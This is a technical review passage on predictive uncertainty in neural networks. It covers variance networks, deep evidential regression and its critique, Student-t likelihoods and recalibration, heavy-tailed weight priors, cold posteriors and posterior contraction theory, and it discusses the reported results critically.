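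The predicted variance is too small partly because each input usually has only one outcome. A flexible network can move its predicted mean towards that outcome, and a variance close to zero then minimises the log loss. Even if the predicted mean were correct, the squared error at a single point would be a poor estimate of the variance. With Gaussian noise, it is below the true variance 68 percent of the time.

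Outside the range of the data, the predicted variance is arbitrary because the loss contains $\sigma^2(x)$ only at the training inputs. Two networks with the same outputs at these inputs have the same loss, even if one predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 at $x = 20$ and the other predicts 100. The prediction there depends on the network's architecture, starting weights and training details. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) concludes that a single network of this kind cannot guarantee robust uncertainty, and proposes adding artificial inputs from outside the data during training.

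Detlefsen and colleagues combined four remedies:

1. Build each training batch from groups of neighbouring points, so that several outcomes help to estimate the variance in the same region.
2. Train the mean and the variance alternately instead of together.
3. Replace the single variance with an inverse-gamma distribution, whose parameters $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are outputs of neural networks. Averaging over the variance gives a Student-t prediction with $2a(x)$ degrees of freedom.
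4. Make the variance approach a chosen value $\eta$ far from the data.

The third remedy allows for uncertainty about the variance, but it does not solve the problem of extrapolation. The data determine $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ no better at unfamiliar inputs than they determined $\sigma^2(x)$, so both the width and the degrees of freedom are arbitrary there. The increase in width comes from the fourth remedy, which uses the formula

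$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \big(1 - s(d)\big)\,\sigma^2(x) + s(d)\,\eta$$

Here $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest of several points that represent the training data, and $s(d)$ rises from about 0 to 1 as $d$ grows. *Variational Variance* (2020) describes $\eta$ as a larger variance that is fixed in advance. The modeller therefore decides how wide the prediction is far from the data, and a Gaussian prediction would also widen there.

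Detlefsen and colleagues report that the combined method had the best test log loss, or tied for it, on 10 of 13 datasets. The table gives five examples.

| Dataset | Single Gaussian network | Deep ensemble | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.64 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Concrete | 4.23 | 3.06 | 1.78 |
| Power plant | 4.26 | 2.77 | 1.19 |
| Protein | 2.95 | 2.80 | 2.83 |
| Yacht | 4.12 | 1.18 | 0.07 |

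The neural networks' mean predictions had similar errors, so most of the difference between the networks should come from their uncertainty estimates. Of the separate remedies tested on four datasets, the neighbouring batches and the inverse-gamma distribution helped most.

However, some of the reported scores are inconsistent. On the power-plant data, a Gaussian process has a root mean squared error of 4.65 and a log loss of 1.90. A Gaussian prediction with that error and a constant standard deviation cannot have an average log loss below 2.96, and a Gaussian process trained on thousands of points has a nearly constant standard deviation. The scores may not all be in the same units, so the size of the gains is doubtful.

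A test on weather data is easier to interpret because more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures show how much the temperature on each calendar date varies. The combined method's predicted variances were closest to the observed ones, followed closely by those of the deep ensemble and the Gaussian process. The single Gaussian network, the Bayesian network and dropout all severely underestimated the variance.

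### Deep evidential regression

Detlefsen and colleagues did not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) proposes estimating both with one network and a single weight setting. For each input, the network outputs the four parameters, $m$, $\kappa$, $a$ and $b$, of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of the outcome. In the earlier example with five observations, $\kappa$ came from counting data. Here it still acts as a count of observations of the mean, but the network outputs it.

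The method then reads three quantities from the outputs:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(\mu) = m}_{\text{prediction}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(v) = \frac{b}{a-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \frac{b}{\kappa(a-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Averaging over $\mu$ and $v$ gives a Student-t prediction with $2a$ degrees of freedom, centre $m$ and squared scale $(b/a)(1 + 1/\kappa)$. The training loss for an outcome $y$ is

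$$-\log p(y) + \lambda\,|y - m|\,(2\kappa + a)$$

The first term is the log loss of the Student-t prediction. The second penalises the network for assigning high evidence to wrong predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network needs only one pass to make a prediction, whereas dropout and ensembles need several.

On nine standard datasets, Amini and colleagues' method had the lowest log loss or was statistically tied for it. On the protein data, it scored 2.63, compared with 2.83 for an ensemble and 2.89 for dropout. On the power-plant data, it scored 2.81, about the same as an ensemble's 2.79 but well above the 1.19 that Detlefsen and colleagues reported for their Student-t network. Amini and colleagues also trained networks on over 27,000 photographs of indoor scenes to estimate the distance to the object in each pixel. On new indoor scenes, their method had a calibration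 error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout.

### Why the loss cannot determine the epistemic term

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, pointed out that the Student-t prediction depends on $b$ and $\kappa$ only through the product $b(1 + 1/\kappa)$, so different pairs of $b$ and $\kappa$ can give the same prediction. The table shows three such pairs, all with $a = 2$ and $b(1 + 1/\kappa) = 2$.

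| κ | b | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty factor 2κ + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 202 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

All three predictions are the same Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and a variance of 2, so they have the same log loss for every outcome. The penalty is always lower for a smaller $\kappa$. The total loss is therefore lowest at $\kappa = 0$ whatever the data are, with all the variance labelled epistemic. In practice, training stops before $\kappa$ reaches 0.

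Meinert and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with 50 random starts to see what $\kappa$ measures when training stops. They drew 1,000 inputs between −4 and 4 and set each outcome to $x^3$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3. The estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, less than a quarter of the true value. The scale of the Student-t, which combines both kinds of uncertainty, was close to 3.

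As in the original experiment, the epistemic term was large outside the training range. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the speed of training. The penalty lowers $\kappa$ in proportion to the current error, so $\kappa$ ends up smallest where the network was slowest to fit the mean. Early errors are largest near −4 and 4, where $x^3$ is largest, and the network may continue the downward trend in $\kappa$ beyond those points. If so, the epistemic term might not rise outside the training range when the hardest region to fit is in the middle.

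The criticism applies to the split between the two kinds of uncertainty. The data can still determine the total width of the Student-t on familiar inputs, but its tails are less trustworthy because the penalty also lowers $a$. In the experiment, $a$ stayed near 2, which gives 4 degrees of freedom, even though the noise was Gaussian and there were 1,000 data points. Fitting the scale of such a Student-t to Gaussian noise gives a 95 percent interval that covers about 98 percent of outcomes, so the heavy tails made the prediction slightly underconfident.

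Meinert and colleagues tried modified losses but reported that these did not fundamentally fix the problem. They regard the method as a heuristic whose relative values can still be useful, for example for deciding when to ask a human. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) repeats their conclusion that the method's success is probably an artefact of optimisation.

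### Student-t likelihoods in variational networks

The methods so far use the Student-t in a network with a single weight setting. In July 2026, Hsia and colleagues tested it as the likelihood of Bayesian networks trained by variational inference, with independent Gaussians for the weights. They compared the Student-t, with 5 degrees of freedom throughout, to a Gaussian likelihood and a skewed one, and repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds.

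Their simplest data were again $x^3$ plus Gaussian, skewed or Student-t noise. For each amount of data, they made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of the three kinds of noise and four network shapes. The table shows how often each likelihood had a significantly better CRPS than the others.

| Points in the dataset | Gaussian best | Student-t best | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
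| 3,000 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The Gaussian likelihood did better with 300 data points, especially under Gaussian noise, where it won for three of the four network shapes. With more data, the Student-t likelihood usually won or tied, even under Gaussian noise. In a harder problem with 20 inputs, five outputs and five kinds of noise, the Student-t won 63 of 80 comparisons and the Gaussian won 8, four of them on data with Student-t noise. The Student-t likelihood usually improves CRPS in this setup, as the earlier results on electricity demand and a power plant also suggest.

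It is much less clear that heavy tails are the reason. Some of the largest gaps come from Gaussian networks that hardly learned anything. With 3,000 points, Gaussian noise and four layers of eight units, the Gaussian networks stopped training after an average of 38 passes through the data, with a mean squared error of 133. The Student-t networks continued for 144 passes and reached an error of 11. With two layers of 16 units, both kinds of network trained properly and had a CRPS of 0.13. The Student-t likelihood may therefore mainly have made training more reliable, which is useful but is not evidence about the shape of the noise.

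The study also gives little evidence that the Student-t likelihood improves calibration. It left the calibration plots about the same and narrowed the intervals in an example forecast, so switching to it could make predictions less cautious, even if the user wanted the opposite. The study did not test any out-of-distribution inputs.

For a Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom, the study's formula gives a scale of almost zero, so the very poor result does not show that very heavy tails are harmful. This distribution has no finite variance to match, so a fair test would have to set the scale in another way.

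### Recalibrating a Gaussian model with a Student-t

One can also train with a Gaussian and add the heavy tails afterwards. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, did this for networks that locate keypoints, such as a person's knees and elbows, in photographs. They left the trained network unchanged and added layers that predict a 2 × 2 matrix $\Sigma$ for each keypoint, which describes the size and direction of the probable error. They trained these layers with a Gaussian log loss.

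They then recalibrated the predictions on separate photographs in two ways. The Gaussian version multiplies $\Sigma$ by one number for each type of keypoint, much like temperature scaling. The Student-t version fits a multiplier and a number of degrees of freedom for each type. Neither version changes the predicted locations, so any difference in score comes from the predicted uncertainty.

The researchers recalibrated on a fifth of a standard set of validation photographs and tested on the rest. In the table, the coverage error is the average gap between stated and observed coverage, in percentage points. The variance error is the average relative gap between the predicted and actual size of the errors, across groups of keypoints with similar predicted uncertainty.

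| Network | Coverage error, Gaussian | Coverage error, Student-t | Variance error, Gaussian | Variance error, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-NAS Nano | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| YOLO-NAS Large | 6.0 | 0.2 | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| YOLO26 Nano | 5.5 | 0.6 | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| YOLO26 Large | 6.6 | 0.4 | 6.1% | 7.4% |

The Student-t reduced the coverage error at least tenfold and improved the log loss in all four networks. The variance error improved less, and for YOLO26 Large it was worse than with the Gaussian. This is good evidence that the pooled errors had heavy tails and that a Student-t can correct for them on photographs like those used for recalibration.

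For YOLO-NAS Large, Gaussian recalibration raised the coverage error from 2.5 to 6.0 points. A Gaussian multiplier has to match the average squared error, which a few very large errors can dominate. The predictions then become too wide for ordinary errors but still have too little probability in the far tails. A Student-t with adjustable degrees of freedom can fit both the ordinary errors and the far tails.

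Noise doesn't explain all of these tails. A network may also confuse a left leg with a right one, which puts the knee and ankle in the wrong place. The loss function used to train the original networks has almost no gradient for very large errors, so training does little to correct them. Klushyn and colleagues measured calibration only for people whom the network had located roughly correctly, so the results exclude the worst failures.

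Heavy tails are not necessary in every application. The researchers also used the method to find runway corners from an approaching aircraft. A Gaussian was much better calibrated on this task than on photographs of people, probably because runways vary less in shape and are rarely hidden. They did not try the Student-t version on runways because the navigation system needs Gaussian inputs.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

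Very little of this evidence concerns OOD inputs, and none of these studies measured the coverage of both Gaussian and Student-t predictions on them. Foong and colleagues examined gaps between clusters of data, but mainly compared the approximations with a more accurate posterior rather than with outcomes. Detlefsen and colleagues showed wider predictions outside the data on a toy problem, but their choice of $\eta$ determined the width.

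Amini and colleagues tested their network for estimating indoor depth on photographs of outdoor driving. Its predictions became more uncertain, and the increase was about as useful for detecting the outdoor images as the increase with dropout or ensembles. They used the outdoor images to test detection, and measured calibration on indoor scenes.

Meinert and colleagues obtained a similar separation with an ordinary network that predicted a single Gaussian. After 26,000 training steps, the predicted standard deviation was well calibrated on indoor scenes. After 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but separated indoor from outdoor images better. Detecting the outdoor images therefore required neither heavy tails nor a separate epistemic term.

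Klushyn and colleagues tested one shifted case, a landing in fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, using only the Gaussian version. The network failed to locate the runway properly in several frames, and its predicted uncertainty did not consistently reflect these errors. The Student-t version would have had heavier tails, but its multipliers and degrees of freedom are constants fitted to familiar images, so fog would not change them. Only the predicted matrix $\Sigma$, which both versions share, could have widened the distribution further.

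## Do heavy-tailed weight priors improve calibration?

Heavy-tailed weight priors have improved the accuracy and log loss of fully connected networks, but have not consistently improved their calibration. In convolutional networks, Gaussian priors have mostly done better, and in regression no prior has had a clear advantage. Theorists have proved that heavy-tailed weights help a network learn functions of unknown smoothness, but these theorems do not guarantee that the network's intervals have the right coverage.

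The priors that researchers call heavy-tailed differ greatly. The table gives the probability that a single weight lies far from zero under each prior, when all the priors have mean zero and the same variance.

| Prior over weights | Beyond 4 standard deviations | Beyond 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.00006 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| Logistic | 0.0014 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Laplace | 0.0035 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
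| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.0062 | 0.0004 |

In a network with a million weights, the Student-t prior produces about 420 weights beyond 10 standard deviations, the Laplace prior about one, and the Gaussian prior none. All four priors have finite variance, so before training, the outputs of a wide enough network with independent weights are nearly Gaussian under any of them.

### The tails of trained weights

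In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining the weights that ordinary training produces. They trained a fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, without any prior or penalty on the weights. In both networks the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them better. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the layers near the input had heavy-tailed weights and the later layers had nearly Gaussian ones. Neighbouring weights within a convolutional filter also tended to have similar values.

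The heavy tails likely arise because useful features often occupy a small part of an image. A unit connected to every pixel then needs a few large weights and many close to zero, and a Gaussian prior gives this combination little probability.

The histograms do not prove that each weight should have its own heavy-tailed prior, because they pool weights from different positions, and Gaussian weights with different variances also look heavy-tailed when pooled. A Gaussian prior with a larger variance at some positions could describe such weights equally well. Fortuin and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that the training algorithm can produce heavy tails by itself. They used the histograms only to suggest priors, which they then tested in Bayesian networks.

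### Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors compared

Fortuin and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) priors. For convolutional networks they added a Gaussian prior that correlates neighbouring weights in a filter. Their sampler needs less computation than HMC because it estimates gradients from small batches of data. They ran five chains for every combination of prior, network, dataset and temperature. Each chain made 2,700 passes through the training set and kept 250 samples.

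The sampler was checked by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them. The ratio should be close to 1, and 1.01 is a common upper limit. For the log loss of the small networks it was at most 1.009, but for the ResNet it reached 1.125, so the ResNet results are less reliable.

In fully connected networks, both heavy-tailed priors lowered the test error and log loss on handwritten digits and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In the digit experiments, the advantage remained when the prior variance was four times larger or smaller.

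Heavy-tailed priors made calibration worse in networks trained on digits but improved it in networks trained on clothing. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection stayed about the same for digits and got worse for clothing. Log loss and calibration can move in opposite directions because log loss also rewards sharpness. The two measures for digits also came from different images, ordinary digits for log loss and rotated ones for calibration. The heavy-tailed priors may therefore have worked well on ordinary digits without lowering confidence enough on rotated ones.

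In convolutional networks, the Gaussian priors did better on almost every measure; the exception was calibration on clothing images. But most of the differences appeared only when the researchers sharpened the posterior. With the ordinary posterior, all the priors performed about equally well. In the ResNet with a sharpened posterior, heavier tails did not help, but a Gaussian prior that modelled correlations between weights considerably improved both calibration and OOD detection.

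The regression experiments used fully connected networks on nine standard datasets. The Student-t prior had the lowest median squared error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. The ratio used to check whether the chains had converged was between 1.5 and 2.5, so the samplers had not explored the whole posterior. The experiments compared squared errors, which depend on the centres of the predictions, so they do not show whether a heavy-tailed prior improves the tails of the predictive distribution.

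The approximation can also hide the effect of a prior. When Fortuin and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment using variational inference with a separate Gaussian for each weight, all the priors gave similar results. If the data do not constrain a weight, its posterior should match its heavy-tailed prior, but this approximation can only represent that posterior as a Gaussian.

### Cold posteriors

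Sharpening the posterior can improve a Bayesian network's predictions, which many researchers took as a sign that Gaussian priors are wrong. A cold posterior raises the ordinary posterior to a power above 1 and normalises the result:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad 0 < T < 1$$

The temperature $T$ applies to the distribution over weights, unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, which divides the logits. At $T = 0.1$, every observation counts ten times.

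In the toy case with three weight settings, the posterior probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Cooling the posterior makes the predictions at x = 6 much narrower:

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B and of C | Standard deviation at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.53 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the average approaches the prediction of the MAP estimate. Cooling therefore removes the epistemic uncertainty that a Bayesian network is supposed to add.

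As Fortuin and colleagues recount, Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that cold posteriors often gave lower error and log loss than the ordinary posterior, which has temperature $T = 1$. This is called the cold posterior effect. If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampler is accurate, no other temperature should do better on average, so a benefit from cooling suggests that one of these conditions fails. Wenzel and colleagues mainly suspected the Gaussian prior.

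This could be tested, since a better prior should make cooling unnecessary. In the fully connected networks of Fortuin and colleagues, cooling helped with the Gaussian prior, but with heavy-tailed priors it either did not help or made results worse. Temperatures above 1 also made results worse with the heavy-tailed priors, so the ordinary posterior was about the best choice for them. These results are good evidence that the Gaussian prior was part of the problem in these networks.

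The test results were different for convolutional networks. In the ResNet, the correlated Gaussian prior performed best but slightly increased the cold posterior effect. In the smaller convolutional networks, cooling improved predictions with Gaussian priors but worsened them with heavy-tailed priors, which therefore showed no cold posterior effect. A prior that passes the test can thus still predict less well than one that fails it.

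Nor is the effect a reliable guide to calibration. With convolutional networks, cooling improved calibration on clothing but worsened it on digits and photographs.

### Data augmentation and the likelihood

A different possible explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. Fortuin and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 photographs by a few pixels and flipped half of them. Without these changes, the effect almost disappeared. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation and no longer found the effect.

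Data augmentation may make cooling useful because the network trains on many versions of each photograph, while the likelihood counts them as one observation. If the extra versions contain real information, for example that a flipped cat is still a cat, the posterior should be narrower than the usual formula makes it. Cooling narrows it, but only crudely. Counting each version as a new observation would also be wrong, because the versions are not independent.

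Researchers disagree about which part of the model is changed by data augmentation. Fortuin and colleagues describe Aitchison's argument that the likelihood is wrong, which is consistent with augmentation adding terms to the likelihood and leaving the prior unchanged. They also describe van der Wilk and colleagues' proposal to put the information from augmentation in the prior, by allowing only functions that give the same answer for an image and its altered copies.

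Data augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. Fortuin and colleagues describe using augmentation only for photographs, yet cooling the posterior also improved their fully connected digit classifiers with Gaussian priors. The effect probably has several causes, with an unsuitable prior more important in fully connected networks and augmentation more important in image networks like the ResNet.

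Izmailov and colleagues found no general need for cold posteriors in their HMC study. They varied the temperature for a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary posterior had the best accuracy and log loss, while slightly colder ones had a somewhat lower ECE.

### Prior families in the HMC study

Izmailov and colleagues compared three priors on the same film reviews: a Gaussian, a logistic with the same variance, and a mixture of two Gaussians, one with four times the variance of the other. The last two are heavy-tailed in the loose sense.

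| Prior over weights | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | 0.304 |

Both alternatives had slightly lower ECE than the Gaussian, but the mixture had worse log loss and accuracy. Each row comes from 80 samples of a single chain, so chance could account for differences this small. The experiment also provides little evidence about very heavy tails, because a logistic prior produces weights beyond 10 standard deviations about 16,000 times less often than a Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom.

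### When overconfident networks have a calibrated average

The scale of a Gaussian prior also mattered little. Izmailov and colleagues tried a range of variances on photographs and film reviews, drawing 40 samples from one chain for each. Very small variances hurt the predictions, but large ones did little harm, and every variance gave better results than ordinary training.

A wide prior may favour confident classifiers, and a flexible network may be able to fit the training data with large weights. The softmax probabilities of each sampled network are then already close to 0 or 1, so making the weights larger barely changes them. For some photographs, successive HMC samples switched between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and near 0.

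For example, suppose that every sampled network gives 99.9 percent to one of two classes, and 80 percent of the networks choose the first class. The average probability of the first class is

$$0.8 \times 0.999 + 0.2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.80$$

If the first class is right for 80 percent of such inputs, the averaged prediction is calibrated even though each network is badly overconfident. A randomly chosen network has an expected log loss of 2.21, compared with 0.50 for the averaged prediction. If a wider prior raises each network's confidence from 99.9 to 99.999 percent, the averaged prediction stays at 80 percent.

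The averaged prediction is calibrated only if the sampled networks disagree about as often as they should. If they all predict the same class, averaging cannot correct their overconfidence. A heavy-tailed prior can therefore improve such a classifier's calibration only by changing how often the networks disagree, not by increasing the logits alone. Regression has no softmax to limit the effect of large weights, so the prior's scale and tails can directly affect the predictive distribution wherever the data leave weights undetermined.

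### Architecture or weight prior?

Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the architecture matters more than the prior over weights, because the two together determine the prior over functions. They found no strong evidence that standard Gaussian priors are particularly bad. Fortuin and colleagues concluded that independent Gaussian priors of equal variance are often not the best choice, but they did not expect any one prior to suit every architecture and task.

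The results conflict less than the conclusions do. The HMC study compared prior families on a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, and prior scales on that network and a ResNet. In the convolutional networks of Fortuin and colleagues, the priors also performed similarly at $T = 1$. The clear advantage of heavy tails was in fully connected networks, whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional filter covers a small patch of the image, whereas a fully connected unit takes every pixel as input and has to learn near-zero weights for most of them to detect a local feature. A heavy-tailed prior, which allows a few large weights among many small ones, may partly compensate for this.

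This would explain better accuracy but does not imply better calibration under distribution shift. With either Gaussian or heavy-tailed priors, weights that the training data do not constrain stay random. HMC with a Laplace prior failed completely on brightened and foggy digits.

### Learning functions of unknown smoothness

Statistical theory gives a separate reason to use heavy-tailed weights. Suppose that $n$ observations equal an unknown function $f_0$ of $d$ inputs plus Gaussian noise. If $f_0$ has smoothness $\beta$, which roughly counts how many derivatives it has, the best possible rate at which the error can shrink in the worst case is

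$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)}$$

For a function with $\beta = 1$ and one input, halving the error takes 8 times as much data. With ten inputs, it takes 4,096 times as much. Learning can be much faster if the function has a simpler structure. For example, a sum of ten one-input functions can be learned about as fast as a function of one input.

Castillo and Egels (2024) proved in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* that a heavy-tailed prior removes the usual need to match a network's size to the unknown smoothness and structure of $f_0$. Their network has about $\sqrt n$ units per layer and slightly more than $\log n$ layers, whatever the function. Under the prior, each weight is a constant $\sigma$ times a variable with power-law tails, such as a Cauchy. The posterior then approaches $f_0$ at the best possible rate, up to powers of $\log n$.

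The constant $\sigma$ is slightly below $e^{-(\log n)^2}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{-21}$ for 1,000 observations. The prior therefore puts nearly every weight close to zero, which prevents overfitting, but its tails still allow a few large weights. With this $\sigma$, the log probability that a weight exceeds 1 in absolute value is about −48 under a Cauchy prior and about $-10^{41}$ under a Gaussian prior of the same scale. A thousand observations can provide enough evidence to overcome the Cauchy prior's penalty on such a weight, but not the Gaussian prior's.

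The theorem does not explain the experiments of Fortuin and colleagues. They set their prior variances by a common rule for initializing weights, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.14 in a layer with 100 inputs. Their Student-t priors also had finite variance, and their networks had a fixed size.

### How the rate depends on the tails

Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, studied priors between the Gaussian and those with power-law tails. Their densities are proportional to $\exp(-|x|^p/p)$, which is Gaussian for $p = 2$, Laplace for $p = 1$, and heavier-tailed for smaller $p$. One model represents the function as a sum of waves with random coefficients. If the prior assumes smoothness $\alpha$ but the true smoothness $\beta$ is lower, the posterior's rate is

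$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta + 1 + p(\alpha - \beta))}$$

The term $p(\alpha - \beta)$ is the penalty for the wrong assumption, and it vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. A rough function needs larger coefficients than are typical under the prior, and heavy tails make these more probable.

The experiment used a true function with $\beta = 1$, wave priors with $\alpha = 2$, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The scale of the network priors was chosen without knowledge of $\beta$. The table gives the average distance between the true function and functions drawn from the posterior.

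| p | Theoretical rate, waves | Waves, 400 points | Waves, 4,000 points | Network, 400 points | Network, 4,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | $n^{-0.20}$ | 0.123 | 0.075 | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| 1 (Laplace) | $n^{-0.25}$ | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 1/2 | $n^{-0.29}$ | 0.092 | 0.043 | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| 1/4 | $n^{-0.31}$ | 0.105 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.051 |

For the waves, most of the improvement came from replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior, and going from 1/2 to 1/4 did not help at these sample sizes. For the networks, the differences were much larger. The Gaussian network hardly learned the function, whose root mean square is about 1.4, and ten times more data did not help.

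Part of the Gaussian network's failure came from the scale of its prior. Choosing the scale using the true smoothness reduced its error with 4,000 points from 0.902 to 0.211. The same change reduced the error only from 0.051 to 0.042 with the heavy-tailed prior $p = 1/4$, so the choice of scale mattered much less with heavy tails.

Agapiou and colleagues also connect these priors to deep networks with Gaussian weights, whose units have heavier tails in deeper layers. They informally compare the prior with $p = 2/L$ to a Gaussian network of $L$ layers. The comparison accounts for the tails of individual outputs but leaves out the dependence between outputs, so it does not prove that deep Gaussian networks adapt in the same way.

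### Why a contraction rate does not guarantee coverage

These theorems are about contraction. A posterior contracts at rate $\varepsilon_n$ if, for some constant $M$, the probability it gives to functions within $M\varepsilon_n$ of the truth tends to 1. This limits how far the posterior can be from the truth, but does not require its width to match its error. A posterior that puts all its probability on a single estimate can contract at the best rate, even though its intervals have zero width and almost never contain the truth.

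The simplest example is estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from $n$ observations, with a flat prior. Raising the likelihood to a power $a$ gives a posterior centred on the sample mean with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{an}$.

| Power a | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95 percent interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $2/\sqrt n$ | 99.99% |
| 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | 95% |
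| 4 | $0.5/\sqrt n$ | 67% |
| 100 | $0.1/\sqrt n$ | 16% |

All four posteriors contract at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, and more data do not change their coverage. The last two correspond to cold posteriors with temperatures 0.25 and 0.01.

The main theorems on heavy-tailed weights use powers below 1, because the proofs are easier. Castillo and Egels also have a theorem for the ordinary posterior, but it requires an unusual prior on the noise variance $v$, proportional to $v^{(1-b)n/2}e^{-bv}$ for a fixed $b$ between 0 and 1. If $R$ is the sum of squared errors, multiplying this prior by the Gaussian likelihood gives

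$$v^{(1-b)n/2}e^{-bv} \times v^{-n/2}e^{-R/2v} = v^{-bn/2}\,e^{-R/2v}\,e^{-bv}$$

For large $n$ this peaks near $v = R/(bn)$. The squared error per observation, $R/n$, approaches the true noise variance, so with $b = 1/2$ the model estimates twice that variance. Its 95 percent intervals for new outcomes would cover about 99.4 percent, even though the estimated function converges to the true function at a near-optimal rate.

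Contraction also provides no guarantee for OOD inputs. The theorems measure distance by the squared error averaged over the distribution of training inputs, so regions where that distribution has no probability do not affect it. Two posteriors can contract at the same rate and give completely different predictions in those regions.

### A network with Student-t weights

Modellers can also build heavy tails hierarchically, by giving each weight a Gaussian prior with a random variance. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (Amirkhanian and Huber, 2025) uses this construction to give the weights Student-t distributions. Its network processes one observation at a time and updates every distribution with a formula instead of gradient descent. It treats the weights as independent and approximates each layer's values with Student-t distributions.

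To motivate the method, they tested seven existing approaches on six regression datasets. They shifted the test inputs by multiplying them by 0.1 or 2, or by adding three standard deviations. The table gives the average change in log loss and root mean squared error relative to unshifted test data. KBNN, TAGI and probabilistic backpropagation are other methods that update Gaussian weights with formulas.

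| Method | Change in log loss | Change in root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 234% | 245% |
| KBNN | 241% | 23,402% |
| Variational inference | 774% | 9,028% |
| TAGI | 2,734% | over 1,000,000% |
| Markov chain sampling | 9,628% | 4,460% |
| Dropout | over 1,000,000% | 9,680% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | over 1,000,000% | over 1,000,000% |

These large changes do not measure calibration. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, expected log loss rises by 162 percent, from 1.42 to 3.72, when a Gaussian prediction correctly widens from a standard deviation of 1 to 10. The percentages can also become very large when the original log loss is close to zero. The shifts seem to leave the outcomes unchanged, so a doubled input keeps the original input's outcome, which may differ from the one it would really have.

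Amirkhanian and Huber report that their network is more robust on such inputs. Heavy tails are unlikely to be the main reason when there are many training points. All the network's weights share one degrees-of-freedom parameter, which increases by one with each observation. After 1,000 observations, the posterior over the weights is almost exactly Gaussian, even for weights that the data barely constrain. Bayesian linear regression with a shared unknown variance has the same limitation.

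### Priors for functions with jumps

Heavy-tailed weights are most clearly useful when the function has jumps. Habscheid and Glaubitz (2026), in *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors*, explain why with a single hidden unit that computes

$$a\tanh\big(w(x - \xi)\big)$$

The output changes from $-a$ to $a$ around the point $\xi$, and a larger $w$ makes the change more abrupt. To fit a function that is smooth except for a few jumps, the network therefore needs a few very large weights and many small ones. A Gaussian prior makes such large weights so improbable that the network blurs the jumps.

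However, heavy tails can cluster the sharpest jumps near the centre of the input range. A unit with weight $w$ and bias $b$ jumps at $-b/w$. If the bias is independent of the weight and typically around 1, a unit with a weight of 100 jumps within about 0.01 of zero. Habscheid and Glaubitz solve this by giving a unit's weights and bias the same random variance, so that a unit with large weights tends to have a large bias. In a first layer with one input and equal scales for the weight and bias, $b/w$ has a standard Cauchy distribution. Half of the jumps then lie between −1 and 1, and a jump's position does not depend on its sharpness.

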